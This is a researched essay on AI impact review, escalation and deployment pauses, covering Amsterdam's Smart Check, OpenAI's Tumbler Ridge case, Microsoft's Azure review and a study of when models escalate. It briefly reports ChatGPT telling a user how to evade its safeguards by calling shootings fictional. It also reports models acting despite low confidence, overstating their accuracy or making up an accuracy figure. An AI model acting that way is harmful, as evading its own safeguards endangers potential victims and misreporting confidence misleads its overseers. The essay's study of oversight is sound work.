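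To test the model for bias, the city had to decide what would count as fair. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* shows that two measures of fairness gave opposite results. The first model wrongly flagged 17.7% of all non-Dutch applicants and 13.7% of all Dutch ones, which looks like bias against the non-Dutch. But among flagged applicants, 33.3% of the non-Dutch and 39.6% of the Dutch had done nothing that needed investigating, which looks like bias against the Dutch. When two groups differ in how often their applications need investigating, making one measure equal generally makes another less equal.

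The city chose the first measure to spread the burden of wrongful investigations evenly. It then adjusted the weight of different cases in the training data until the model wrongly flagged similar shares of people with Western and non-Western nationalities. In mid-2023 it tried the adjusted model on nearly 1,600 real applications. An enforcement employee checked the results, according to the Dutch government's algorithm register.

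The bias came back in the opposite direction. The table shows which group was more likely to be wrongly flagged at each stage.

| Method of selection | By nationality | By sex |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| First model, tested on past applications | Non-Dutch | Men |
| Adjusted model, tested on past applications | About equal | Men |
| Adjusted model, in the pilot | Dutch | Women |

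In the pilot, women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged. The model also flagged more people for investigation than caseworkers had, and was hardly any better at choosing them. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. The city estimated that the project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

Accounts differ on why the pilot ended. openresearch.amsterdam, a research platform, describes its results as positive and attributes the decision to end it to concerns in the city council. Groot Wassink said he would have found it hard to justify continuing with a biased algorithm, and Lighthouse Reports' analysis of the pilot data supports his claim of bias. He also said that other parties would rightly have criticised him, so politics probably mattered too.

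On one reading, the review worked. The city measured bias, tried to correct it, tested the correction on a limited number of applications, and ended the pilot when the correction failed. Without the measurements, officials might have used the model for years. Stopping was a real decision, because Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about another 12 months to improve the model.

On the other reading, the objectors were right at the start, and the city spent more than a year and exposed real applicants to the model before reaching the same conclusion. Anke van der Vliet, a member of the Participation Council, said it had opposed the pilot partly because of possible discrimination. The council could suggest improvements but not stop the project. The City of Amsterdam (2024) abolished it in January 2024, citing an evaluation that found the system was not working properly.

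The pilot showed that the objectors were right about the model, but it could not settle their objection in principle. Even with an accurate and unbiased model, the city would still have been scoring every applicant to catch the 3% who committed fraud. Better safeguards may not answer this objection either. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged* describes a study in which a hypothetical right of appeal raised benefit recipients' trust in AI only slightly and did not change their basic opposition. Amsterdam would have done better to decide whether such scoring was acceptable before paying to test the model.

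Stopping Smart Check did not make the system fair, because the city went back to caseworkers, whose decisions its own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. The city promised a report on this bias but has postponed it several times. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, called the result "a bit like no decision". The people who reviewed Smart Check examined it closely but had no power to change how caseworkers made decisions.

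### Evasion and neglect

Amsterdam carried out its review, but organisations can avoid one if they decide for themselves whether they need it. Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers who use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to get an independent bias audit and publish a summary. The city's rules cover a tool only if it largely determines the decision, for example because its score counts for more than any other factor. An employer who says that recruiters treat the score as one factor among many can conclude that the law does not apply.

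For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers and the required notices to job applicants from 13. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, since some may not use such tools and others may have decided that theirs fell outside the law's definition. Outsiders cannot tell these cases from violations, and the title refers to this problem.

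Enforcement did little to help. New York State's comptroller reported in December 2025 that the city agency responsible had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible cases at the same companies. Even a completed audit may change nothing, because the law does not forbid employers from using a tool found to be biased.

The university could use the same loophole. Its counsellors decide whom to call, so its managers could say the self-harm detector merely assists the counsellors, even though they would never have heard of most of the flagged students without it.

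Some organisations also bypass their own procedures. In a survey by the consultancy EY, 47% of people who make decisions about AI said they knew of governance being bypassed. EY sells advice on AI governance, so it benefits when companies worry about this. The figure is also weak evidence of how often bypassing happens. If one team in a large company skips a review and every manager hears about it, they could all truthfully answer yes.

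### Is review just box-ticking?

People can also complete every step of a review without thinking about the harms. *Ethics Statements in AI Music Papers* (2025) argues that long checklists like the one NeurIPS adopted make researchers think ethics statements are "about bureaucracy rather than ethics".

In *Engaged AI Governance*, Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos (2026) drew 14 requirements from the EU's AI Act and held a workshop at a startup with about ten people in development and related roles, where the team planned how to meet them. The developers prioritized requirements that would help their own work or the users, but saw those that mainly served to prove compliance as box-ticking. The study covered one small company, and Jarvers was also its AI governance officer, so colleagues may have softened their criticism.

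A more serious worry is that a thorough review can make a bad project look respectable. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who informally advised Amsterdam, said the city had used every tool that responsible AI experts recommend and still gone ahead with "something that is fundamentally a bad idea". De Koning, by contrast, found the many assessments encouraging.

The best argument for impact review is that even a half-hearted one creates records and delay that other people can use. When Lighthouse Reports asked Amsterdam for Smart Check's code and documents, the city supplied them immediately. The journalists could then test for biases the city had not examined, and found the model was more likely to wrongly flag parents. Rotterdam had told them it had never run code to check whether its own welfare model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately.

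Delay gives objectors time to organise. The Participation Council first saw Smart Check more than a year before the pilot, which gave it time to get some of the data removed. At Stanford, the panel can ask a follow-up question because the team has not yet received its funding.

This reply holds only if outsiders can see the records and someone can act on them. An employer in New York who decides that the law does not apply leaves nothing to inspect. The city could fix this by making employers publish their reasons. Nishi and colleagues propose a similar rule for conferences, which would require authors who resubmit a paper to disclose earlier ethics flags in confidence, so that a concern is not lost when the reviewers change. A university buying a self-harm detector could ask the supplier what objections earlier customers had raised.

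### What would show that review prevents harm?

To find out whether impact review changes what is deployed, researchers would have to compare similar projects with and without a review. If many universities were considering the self-harm detector, researchers could randomly assign half of them to a full impact review and let the rest follow their usual purchasing procedure. If the reviewed universities later did better, it probably wouldn't be because they had cared more about students from the start.

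The researchers would need to record each university's plan before the university learned which group it was in, because expecting a review may be enough to make people change a plan. One Stanford engineer described a team spending two hours thinking of bad uses for its technology so that the panel would not embarrass them. A study that compared only the submitted plan with the final one would miss changes made before submission.

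They would then have to follow every university, including any that dropped the detector, and count wrong flags, students who stopped confiding in the chatbot and students who got help in time. They should count these the same way for both groups, since a university that has just had a review may look harder for problems and report more of them. They should also count lost benefits, because a review that blocked every detector would prevent all wrong flags, but some students might die who would otherwise have got help.

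Serious harms are rare, so the study would have to be large. If 5% of deployments caused serious harm and review halved that to 2.5%, researchers would need about 900 deployments in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Microsoft's Sensitive Uses programme took about seven years to receive 1,900 submissions.

A study of whether review changes plans could be much smaller. If 17% of reviewed teams changed their methods, as in the ICLR papers, and only 5% of other teams did, about 100 teams in each group would be enough. Researchers could check a year later whether the new safeguards were still in place.

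## When should a hard case be escalated, and to whom?

Reviewers can disagree even after a careful review, and some cases arise that no reviewer foresaw. Staff then have to decide whether to escalate, which means passing the case to someone with more authority, expertise or independence.

### What an escalation route needs

The university needs two escalation routes. One is for urgent messages, such as one a student sends at two in the morning saying that nobody will have to worry about her much longer. The other is for less urgent disputes, such as whether to turn on the self-harm detector.

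| Part of the route | A worrying message | A dispute about the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The message mentions a plan, or the chatbot's operator is unsure what it means | A counsellor, student representative or reviewer objects in writing |
| Recipient | The counsellor on duty | A panel that includes a counsellor, a student and someone from outside the university |
| Deadline | 15 minutes, then a second counsellor | Three weeks, with the detector off in the meantime |
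| Power to stop | The counsellor can take over from the chatbot | The panel can refuse the detector or switch it off later |
| Record of dissent | A colleague who would have acted differently notes why | Members who disagree write down their reasons |
| Appeal | The student can ask another counsellor to review the record | Either side can go once to the governing body |

An escalation trigger should describe something staff can recognise. A rule such as "escalate serious concerns" leaves a nervous junior employee to decide whether her concern is serious. A deadline for the decision works only if everyone knows what happens when it passes. If the detector stayed on while the panel deliberated, its supporters would have little reason to hurry.

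Who should receive a hard case depends on why the person handling it is stuck. If she doesn't understand the evidence, she needs an expert. If she understands it but has to choose between students' safety and their privacy, she needs someone entitled to make that choice for the university. If she would benefit from a particular answer, she needs someone independent. A senior manager usually has the authority to decide but may lack the expertise and independence.

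### When is escalation worth its cost?

A simple rule is to escalate when the expected loss from deciding alone is greater than the expected loss after escalation plus the cost of escalating. Suppose a mistake would do harm *H*. The first person has a chance *e₁* of making that mistake, the chance after escalation is *e₂*, and escalating costs *C*. She should escalate if:

*e₁* × *H* > *e₂* × *H* + *C*, or equivalently *e₁* > *e₂* + *C* ÷ *H*

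Suppose escalation takes $200 of staff time and the reviewer is wrong 2% of the time.

| Harm from a mistake | Escalate if your own chance of error is above |
|---|---|
| $1,000 | 22% |
| $10,000 | 4% |
| $100,000 | 2.2% |
| $1,000,000 | 2.02% |

Someone with a 10% chance of being wrong should decide the $1,000 case herself and escalate the others. The chance of error that justifies escalating falls quickly as the harm grows, but never below 2%, the reviewer's own error rate, because someone as reliable as the reviewer gains nothing by escalating.

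*C* should also include the harm caused by delay. If waiting for an answer would add $5,000 of harm to the $10,000 case, the threshold rises from 4% to 54%. A counsellor in that position should usually act first and report afterwards.

The rule has two weaknesses. Whoever handles the case first has to estimate her own chance of error, and an overconfident person will escalate too rarely. This is a reason to add fixed triggers, such as any mention of a plan. The rule also assumes that people can recognise a mistake. If the head of counselling and the students' union disagree about the value of privacy, nobody can say how often the panel gets such questions "wrong". Escalation may still be worthwhile because it gives the choice to people who must answer for it, but the formula doesn't account for that benefit.

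### Do language models know when to ask?

An AI agent faces the same choice whenever it can either act or check with a person. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) tested how eight language models make that choice. It assumed that the person is always right (*e₂* = 0), so escalating only takes up that person's time. A model should then escalate whenever its chance of being right is below 1 − *C* ÷ *H*, which is 75% if a mistake is four times as bad as asking.

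The main tests used records of human decisions. The models predicted whether hotel guests would cancel, whether a lender had approved a loan, whether people had rated a Wikipedia comment as toxic, and which of two films a viewer preferred. They usually also received a hint with a stated accuracy, for example that 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700 had got their loan. Each model then chose whether to act on its prediction or ask a person.

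DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju estimated each model's threshold, the accuracy at which it would hand over half its cases. GPT-5-mini's was about 53%, so it tended to act even when it was little better than a coin toss. GPT-5-nano, from the same company, had a threshold of 91%. Two other models were so cautious that their estimated thresholds were above 100%. Neither a model's size nor its design predicted its threshold. The models also overestimated their own accuracy in about two-thirds of the 304 combinations of model and condition.

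Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, made the right choice 62% of the time at first, and 64% when told in the prompt that a mistake was four times as bad as asking. Letting it reason at length did not help by itself, but combining this with the instruction raised the figure to 79%. The same combination raised GPT-5-mini from 65% to 87%.

Training worked better. After training on worked examples of expected-cost calculations, Qwen3.5-9B made almost no errors, even on the film task, which was not in its training. But without the hint, its score fell to about 84% because it made up an accuracy figure. In a grey area, practitioners rarely have a reliable figure to give it.

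These were small or older models, so their particular thresholds are weak evidence about current agents. The variation between models matters more, because an organisation that replaces one model with another could unintentionally change how often its agent asks for help. It should test for this before each replacement.

### The Tumbler Ridge case

In June 2025, Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager from Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, described scenes of gun violence to ChatGPT over several days. OpenAI's software flagged the account and human reviewers read the chats. About a dozen employees discussed what to do, and some urged senior managers to call the Canadian police, according to *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, The Decoder's summary of a Wall Street Journal investigation.

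The managers decided against it. OpenAI's policy required a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others", and they judged that the chats did not meet that threshold. The company closed the account, but Van Rootselaar opened another.

On 10 February 2026 she killed her mother and brother at home. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and finally herself. At least 25 other people were wounded.

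OpenAI officials met a representative of the provincial government the next day to discuss opening an office in Canada. They did not mention the shooter's account, according to a government statement quoted in Global News' *OpenAI's handling of Tumbler Ridge shooter info opens regulation questions*. The day after that, OpenAI asked the province for a contact at the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP). OpenAI found the shooter's second account only after her name became public.

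The worried employees escalated the case to managers who had the authority to act, but the managers had much the same evidence as the reviewers. Neither group could find out whether there were guns in the house, though the police could have. Van Rootselaar had also allegedly simulated a mass shooting on Roblox, a gaming platform, so another company held some of the evidence.

### What OpenAI changed

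Sixteen days after the shooting, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, Ann O'Leary (2026), wrote to Canada's AI minister. She said that OpenAI no longer needed a user to reveal the target, means and timing of an attack before it contacted the police, and that mental health and behavioural experts now helped with difficult cases. Under the new criteria, OpenAI would have reported the account. The company also promised a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and regular checks on the thresholds its software uses.

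O'Leary wrote that work on the criteria had begun "several months ago", so at least some of it came before the shooting. Her letter does not mention a review of accounts that OpenAI had already closed. When an organisation lowers a threshold, it should recheck the cases that narrowly missed the old one. Such a check might have brought this account back to someone's attention before the shooting.

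OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes the company's current escalation process. Software flags an account, then a trained reviewer reads the conversation and looks for patterns over time. The reviewer can dismiss the case, close the account or send it for a deeper investigation, which uses structured criteria to assess the risk. If the investigators find an imminent and credible risk to others, OpenAI tells the police. Users can appeal against a ban, but the document mentions no appeal for an employee who thinks the company should have called the police.

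OpenAI is also adding recipients other than the police. According to its post on teenagers' access to AI, it is extending its alerts for parents to cover cases where it closes a teenager's linked account over violent threats. In April it announced a feature that would let adults name someone to contact if they seem to need support. Neither measure helps if the user has not linked an account or named a contact.

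OpenAI made more than 200 reports to law enforcement between July and September 2026. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) points out that the company gave no earlier figure for comparison and did not say how many reports led to arrests. OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months, starting in early 2027, but has not committed to publishing those numbers.

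### What regulators and courts have said

Canadian law has not yet settled when an AI company must warn the police. David Eby, British Columbia's premier, called for a single national threshold (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town where OpenAI failed to alert police*). The federal privacy commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, called the duty to disclose risks "a separate issue" that Parliament might take up (Narcity, *OpenAI failed to respect privacy laws, probe finds*). He was presenting the results of an investigation, begun in 2023, that found OpenAI had broken Canadian privacy law. The company therefore faced criticism both for mishandling personal information and for not giving some of it to the police.

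In June 2026 the federal government introduced Bill C-34. It would require chatbot companies to act responsibly and have crisis protocols for self-harm, suicide and violence, according to The Canadian Press' *Feds' AI bill good 'first step'* (2026). British Columbia welcomed the bill but said it fell short of what the province wanted. Officials have also called a coroner's inquest.

Victims' families, survivors, the province and the school district have brought 41 lawsuits against OpenAI in California. The plaintiffs claim that two employees who reviewed the account saw a credible threat and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities. One plaintiff, whose wife died at the school, relies on the duty that California's courts placed on psychotherapists after the *Tarasoff* killing. He argues that ChatGPT acted like a therapist for some users, including Van Rootselaar.

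OpenAI replied in November that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist, as McIntyre (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*. It also argued that the US constitution protects conversations with chatbots as free speech. In September it had argued that the cases belonged in British Columbia.

The judge has not yet ruled on whether OpenAI had a duty to warn. On 3 December she ordered the release of most of the chat logs, letting the parties withhold only advice on weapons and explosives, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). The lawsuits also concern how ChatGPT replied to the shooter. Mother Jones reported that the chatbot had told her how to get round its safeguards by describing shootings as fictional. If that is true, better escalation would have fixed only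 part of the problem.

### Should the threshold be lower?

The argument for a lower threshold is that a missed attack is much worse than a mistaken report. If it is 1,000 times worse, and a report would prevent half of the attacks, then reporting does more good than harm whenever the chance of an attack is above about one in 500. "Credible and imminent" seems to require a much higher chance than that. The police can also combine a report with evidence that no company has, and a quiet inquiry may show that there is nothing to worry about.

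But at that threshold, about 499 of every 500 borderline reports would concern someone who was not going to attack anyone. Attackers are so rare among ChatGPT's users that even a good test would produce many such reports. Officers who received hundreds of them would probably investigate each one less thoroughly, so a threshold that makes sense for one report may be too low for many. If reports prevented only 5% of attacks instead of half, the break-even chance would rise from 0.2% to about 2%.

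A mistaken report also does more harm to some people than to others. Some people with obsessive-compulsive disorder have violent thoughts that horrify them and that they don't want to act on. Someone with psychosis may describe violence because she is frightened. An unexpected police visit can worsen either person's condition, and sometimes ends in injury or death. People who learn about the reports may stop describing violent thoughts to the chatbot, including people it could have persuaded to get help. Experts quoted in BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy* urged caution when the government threatened a new law.

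A 25-year-old man in Florida told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month. He was already harassing her by phone and text. OpenAI reported him to the FBI in 2026, and in August he pleaded guilty to three charges and received eight years' probation, according to a USA Today story relayed by IT之家 in *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026).

The outcome in Brazil is less clear. Police held a farmer for 54 days because they believed he planned to kill his eight-year-old son. They found unidentified substances and a noose at his home, and said the search confirmed OpenAI's report. The farmer denies planning to kill his son, and his lawyer says he was talking nonsense to a chatbot. He had not been charged when he was released in August, according to a BBC account carried in InternetUA's *Бразильця заарештували після того, як він розповів ChatGPT, що хоче вбити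 сина* (2026).

Investigators in Florida received the user's messages without ChatGPT's replies, and the Brazilian farmer's lawyer says the same happened in his case. Without the replies, it is harder to tell a plan from a story that the chatbot had encouraged. Experts in Diniz (2026), *Ele contou ao ChatGPT que queria matar o filho e foi preso*, raised the need for the full context. The two cases show that a report can reach the police before anyone is killed, but they are not evidence for a lower threshold. Both men had reportedly identified a victim and a rough date, so their chats would probably have met OpenAI's older standard too.

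Each response can have its own threshold. OpenAI could send a case to a clinician on fairly weak evidence, contact the user or someone she had named on somewhat stronger evidence, and call the police only on the strongest. A clinician's confidential reading of a conversation does far less harm than a police visit, so it makes sense to accept many more false alarms for clinician review. OpenAI would still need to publish how often each response was mistaken.

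### Judging the decision without the outcome

Knowing that eight people died makes it hard to judge the June 2025 decision fairly. In experiments published in 1988, the psychologists Jonathan Baron and John Hershey found that people rated the same medical decision as worse if the patient had died. A fair judgment depends on what the managers should have done with the evidence they had. To make it, an investigator would need to know how many other accounts looked equally alarming at the time and how many of those users went on to hurt someone, and can't get either number from the figure of 200 reports.

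OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised in April for not alerting the police, and the company would now decide differently. Neither fact proves that the decision was unreasonable when the managers made it, just as an arrest does not prove that a report was justified.

Some criticisms hold regardless of what happened later. OpenAI closed the account but failed to keep the user off ChatGPT. O'Leary's statement that experts "now" help with difficult cases suggests that they did not routinely do so in June 2025. If the managers could only call the police or close the account, they had no suitable response to a case that worried their staff but fell short of the threshold.

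### When outsiders supply the missing facts

In 2025, some Microsoft employees were protesting against the company's work for the Israeli military, in a campaign called No Azure for Apartheid (Azure is Microsoft's cloud service). That May, Microsoft said that reviews by its own staff and an outside firm had found no evidence that its technology had been used to harm people in Gaza, but it acknowledged that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers.

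In August the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was using Azure to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls. Microsoft asked the law firm Covington & Burling to help with a second review. On 25 September Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told staff that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the report. It had therefore disabled some cloud storage and AI services used by a unit of Israel's defence ministry.

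Microsoft's terms already banned mass surveillance of civilians, so the company had a rule to apply once it accepted the facts. Those facts were hard to find because Microsoft had promised not to read customers' data. Smith thanked the Guardian, whose sources had information that Microsoft could not get itself. OpenAI, by contrast, could read the chats but knew little about the person who wrote them. In both cases, a more senior manager could not have supplied the missing evidence.

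The protests kept pressure on Microsoft, but their effect is difficult to separate from that of the press reports. Microsoft fired several employees who had taken part, including some who had occupied Smith's office, and said that they had broken company policies. In November 2025 it added a way for employees to request a review of how customers were using its technology, anonymously if they wished. A channel like this gives staff an alternative to a sit-in, provided that someone with the power to suspend a contract reads their requests.

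### Committees and outside boards

An internal committee knows the product and can meet quickly, but its members depend on managers whose plans they may have to reject. Its votes on linked questions can also produce contradictory answers. An outside board is more independent, but it needs information and some power over the decision.

Axon, which makes Tasers, had an outside AI ethics board that was independent but had little power. In 2022 the board voted 8 to 4 against a small trial of drones armed with Tasers. A few weeks later, after a mass shooting at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced that it would develop Taser drones for schools. Nine board members resigned, and Axon paused the project. The resignations had more effect than the vote, but members who resign can no longer review the company's later cases.

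Google's outside council never considered a case. The company announced it in March 2019 and dissolved it little more than a week later, after employees objected to one of the members. Meta's Oversight Board has firmer powers, since Meta has agreed to follow its rulings on individual posts. But Meta can refuse the policy changes the board recommends.

Formal power over a company does not guarantee independence either. Nine of the 11 directors of the OpenAI Foundation, the charity that controls OpenAI, also sit on the company's board, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a page critical of the company. Those nine have to weigh the charity's mission against the interests of investors, whom they also represent. When the charity's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, most of the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within five days.

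The university could give its panel more protection than these boards had. The students' union and a professional body for counsellors could each choose a member, so administrators could not pick only people who agreed with them. The panel could have the right to see error rates and complaints and to suspend the detector until the governing body met. Administrators who wanted to overrule the panel would have to publish their reasons.

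### When the internal route fails

An employee who has lost an internal argument may consider going to a regulator or a journalist. The philosopher Richard De George proposed a well-known test for this in the early 1980s. He argued that whistleblowing is permissible if the organisation threatens serious harm to the public, the employee has told her superior, and she has then tried the other internal channels, up to the board if necessary. It becomes a duty if she also has documents that would convince an impartial observer and good reason to think that going public will prevent the harm.

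The test protects organisations from hasty accusations, but working through every internal channel takes time. That delay may be reasonable if a company is ignoring evidence of bias in its software, but it is less so if someone may be about to attack a school. But a reviewer who called the police herself would reveal a user's private messages on her own judgement, perhaps after more experienced colleagues had disagreed. This is a good reason to give reviewers a rapid appeal to an expert who took no part in the first decision.

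Whistleblower law offers limited help in grey areas because it mostly protects reports of illegal conduct. Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind made this complaint in a 2024 open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent expert body, and not to punish those who went public after other routes had failed.

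California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, protects certain safety staff who report a catastrophic risk, even if their employer has broken no law. It also requires the largest developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. But it defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident, so it would probably not protect an employee worried about one user with a gun.

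An employer can promise more protection than the law requires. The university could protect any staff member who reports a concern about the chatbot in good faith, even if every option is lawful and she turns out to be wrong. It could write the same promise into its contract with the supplier, whose engineers may be the first to notice that the detector misses students.

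## When is it worth pausing a deployment to learn more?

A panel that receives a hard case may find that nobody inside or outside the organisation knows enough to decide. It can then order a deliberate pause, which means holding a system back for a stated reason while people assess its harms or build safeguards. Pauses have drawbacks, so the panel needs a way to judge whether what it might learn is worth the delay.

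### A worked example

Suppose a new system will produce a benefit of 100 if it is benign and a harm of 200 if it is not. Its developers put the chance that it is benign at 0.7. If they deploy it now, the expected value (the average of the possible results, weighted by their probabilities) is 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 200 = 10. Never deploying it has a value of 0, so developers who had to decide today and cared only about expected value would deploy it.

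Now suppose they could find out immediately and for free which kind of system they had. They would deploy a benign one and scrap a harmful one, which is worth 0.7 × 100 = 70. The value of information is how much learning something is expected to improve a decision, in this case 70 − 10 = 60.

A real pause takes time. Suppose it cuts the benefit by a tenth, to 90, and leaves the possible harm unchanged.

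| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy now | 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 200 | 10 |
| Pause and learn the truth | 0.7 × 90 | 63 |
| Pause for an imperfect test | 0.7 × 0.9 × 90 − 0.3 × 0.2 × 200 | 44.7 |
| Pause and learn nothing | 0.7 × 90 − 0.3 × 200 | 3 |
| Deploy now, but stop any harm after a loss of 20 | 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 20 | 64 |

The imperfect test passes 90% of benign systems and 20% of harmful ones. Even so, waiting for it is worth more than four times as much as deploying now, provided the developers act on the result. If they would deploy the system whatever the test showed, the pause would be worth only 3.

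The answer reverses in the last row, where deploying now beats even a pause in which the developers learn the truth, provided they can spot harm early and stop it after a loss of 20. A pause is therefore most useful when nobody could undo the harm, when people can learn about it without deploying the system, and when the loss from delay is not too large.

In this example, the imperfect test would be worth waiting for even if the pause destroyed 60% of the benefit. But if the developers could stop the harm after a loss of 20, even a perfect test would be worth waiting for only if the pause destroyed less than about 9% of the benefit.

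Nobody would know that the chance of the system being benign was exactly 70%, but a rough estimate may be enough. If the other figures stay the same, pausing for the imperfect test is the best of the first, third and fourth choices in the table, and better than scrapping the system, whenever that chance is between about 33% and 89%. Two developers who estimated it at 50% and 80% could therefore agree to pause without settling whose estimate was right.

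### Why permanent harm is a reason to wait

Economists worked out the argument for pausing to learn more while studying decisions about nature. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) and a separate paper that year by the French economist Claude Henry showed that delaying an irreversible decision can be worthwhile if people will know more later.

The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, uses the example of a forest that someone could clear for farming. Nobody knows yet how valuable the forest is. Keeping it is worth 320 in total if it contains something precious, such as rare genetic material, but only 60 if it doesn't. Waiting and then clearing it is worth 140 in either case. An owner who waits can keep the forest if it turns out to be precious and clear it if it doesn't, but an owner who clears it now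 loses that choice.

Arrow and Fisher called the gain from keeping this choice open "quasi-option value". In symbols, if *A* and *B* are the uncertain future values of two options, it is:

E[max(*A*, *B*)] − max(E[*A*], E[*B*])

The first term is the expected result of learning the values and then choosing the better option, and the second is the result of choosing the option that looks better on average today. The first is never smaller, because someone who has learned the values can still make the choice she would have made without them. In the worked example, the first term is 63 and the second is 3 after the pause, so the option to choose later is worth 60.

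*Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) emphasizes that this result does not depend on disliking risk. A person who cares only about average outcomes should still wait if she will learn enough by waiting, but waiting has no such value if she learns nothing. Fisher admits that generations of cost-benefit analysts, himself included, replaced uncertain benefits with their averages and ignored later learning. An analyst who did that in the worked example would value every pause at 3 and always deploy now.

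Arrow and Fisher assumed an all-or-nothing choice. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that when people can choose how much to invest, the case for caution holds more widely than economists had recognised, but fails if people are very unwilling to give up benefits in one period for benefits in another. Even when the case for caution holds, quasi-option value can be small. The OECD describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which uncertainty justified more conservation, but mattered much less than ordinary questions about what the forests were worth. The university might similarly gain more from deciding how bad a wrong flag is than from refining its estimate of the value of waiting.

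Waiting can also do permanent harm. The OECD points out that if governments wait for better climate science, they may avoid wasting money they cannot recover, but the planet keeps warming. The university has the same problem with its self-harm detector. A student who learns that software reported her may never ask for help again, but if the university pauses the detector, someone may die because nobody noticed she was at risk.

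### Do people learn about harm by waiting or by use?

Two economic models of AI adoption give different advice because they make different assumptions about how people discover harm.

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models a new technology that can spread to every sector of the economy but may turn out to have many harmful uses, which the paper calls a disaster. Some of the sectors that have adopted it by then cannot stop using it. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people learn about this risk as time passes, however little they use the technology. Each year without a disaster makes one less likely, so the best policy is to adopt slowly at first and faster later.

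In their numerical example, a disaster has a 20% chance of ever happening and, if it does happen, arrives after 20 years on average. Their formula implies that the chance of a disaster still to come falls to about 8% after 20 years without one and about 3% after 40. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the technology adds 0.6 percentage points to annual growth, and almost 60 years if it adds 1.8.

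In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a more productive technology should spread more slowly, partly because they assume that a more capable technology does proportionally more damage. In this example, the damage in a sector is between one and five times what the sector produces. Faster growth also makes future output more important relative to present output, so the output lost to a short delay matters relatively little. They warn that the true values are highly uncertain, and that faster adoption could be best if regulation prevented misuse.

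In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Joshua Gans (2024) assumes that the more people use AI, the more likely a regulator is to discover that it is harmful. A laboratory can test whether a drug is toxic, but it is much less able to show how pupils will behave once they all have chatbots, or how a new social media algorithm will affect its users over several years.

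Suppose the gains and losses in the worked example recur in each of two years. A regulator who will learn nothing during the first year should approve the system only if the chance of harm is below one in three. That threshold rises to one in two if the regulator will learn during the first year whether the system is harmful and can withdraw it before the second. At a 40% chance of harm, for example, the first year has an expected loss of 20, but the second has an expected gain of 60 because the system continues only if it is benign.

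The table shows how the chance to learn changes the best rate of adoption in Gans's model. An optimist is someone who expects the benefits to exceed the harms on average.

| How people discover harm | If they can reverse adoption | If they cannot |
|---|---|---|
| By using the system | Adopt faster | Optimists adopt more slowly; pessimists may adopt faster |
| By testing it or waiting | No change | Optimists may adopt more slowly; pessimists do not change |

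A pessimist who could learn nothing would not adopt AI at all, so adopting it faster may mean running a small trial. *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (Gans, 2024) recommended small experiments instead of a pause in development.

The worked example shows when this is good advice. Suppose the developers try the system on a tenth of its users for as long as the pause would have lasted. If the system is harmful, the trial causes a tenth of the harm. If it is benign, those users get its benefits early, which raises the total from 90 to 91. A trial that reveals whether the system is harmful is then worth 0.7 × 91 − 0.3 × 20 = 57.7, which is less than a perfect pause but more than waiting for the imperfect test. But if a trial with a tenth of the users has only a one-in-ten chance of exposing the harm, as in Gans's model, its value falls to 9.1, slightly less than that of releasing the system to everyone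 at once.

Small trials are therefore better at finding common harms than rare ones. If the university tried the detector on 2,000 of its 20,000 students, it would expect about 100 wrong flags, enough for a good estimate of the false-alarm rate. But only about ten of the 2,000 would be at acute risk, too few to tell whether the detector finds 80% of such students or 60%. The trial could also miss a gradual loss of trust across the campus. To check the detection rate, the university could test the software on old conversations whose authors had consented, or ask other universities for their results.

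In most deployments, people learn both by expanding the technology's use and as time passes. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a company that learns in both ways, may be more willing than society to take risks, and may know things that the regulator does not. The paper shows that an "adaptive speed limit" gives the regulator the best worst-case guarantee. The regulator caps the company's expansion in each period, basing each cap on what it has learned. A staged release, which starts with a few users and widens access as evidence comes in, applies the same idea inside one organisation. The proof does not establish how strict the cap should be, and it assumes that nobody can scale the technology back.

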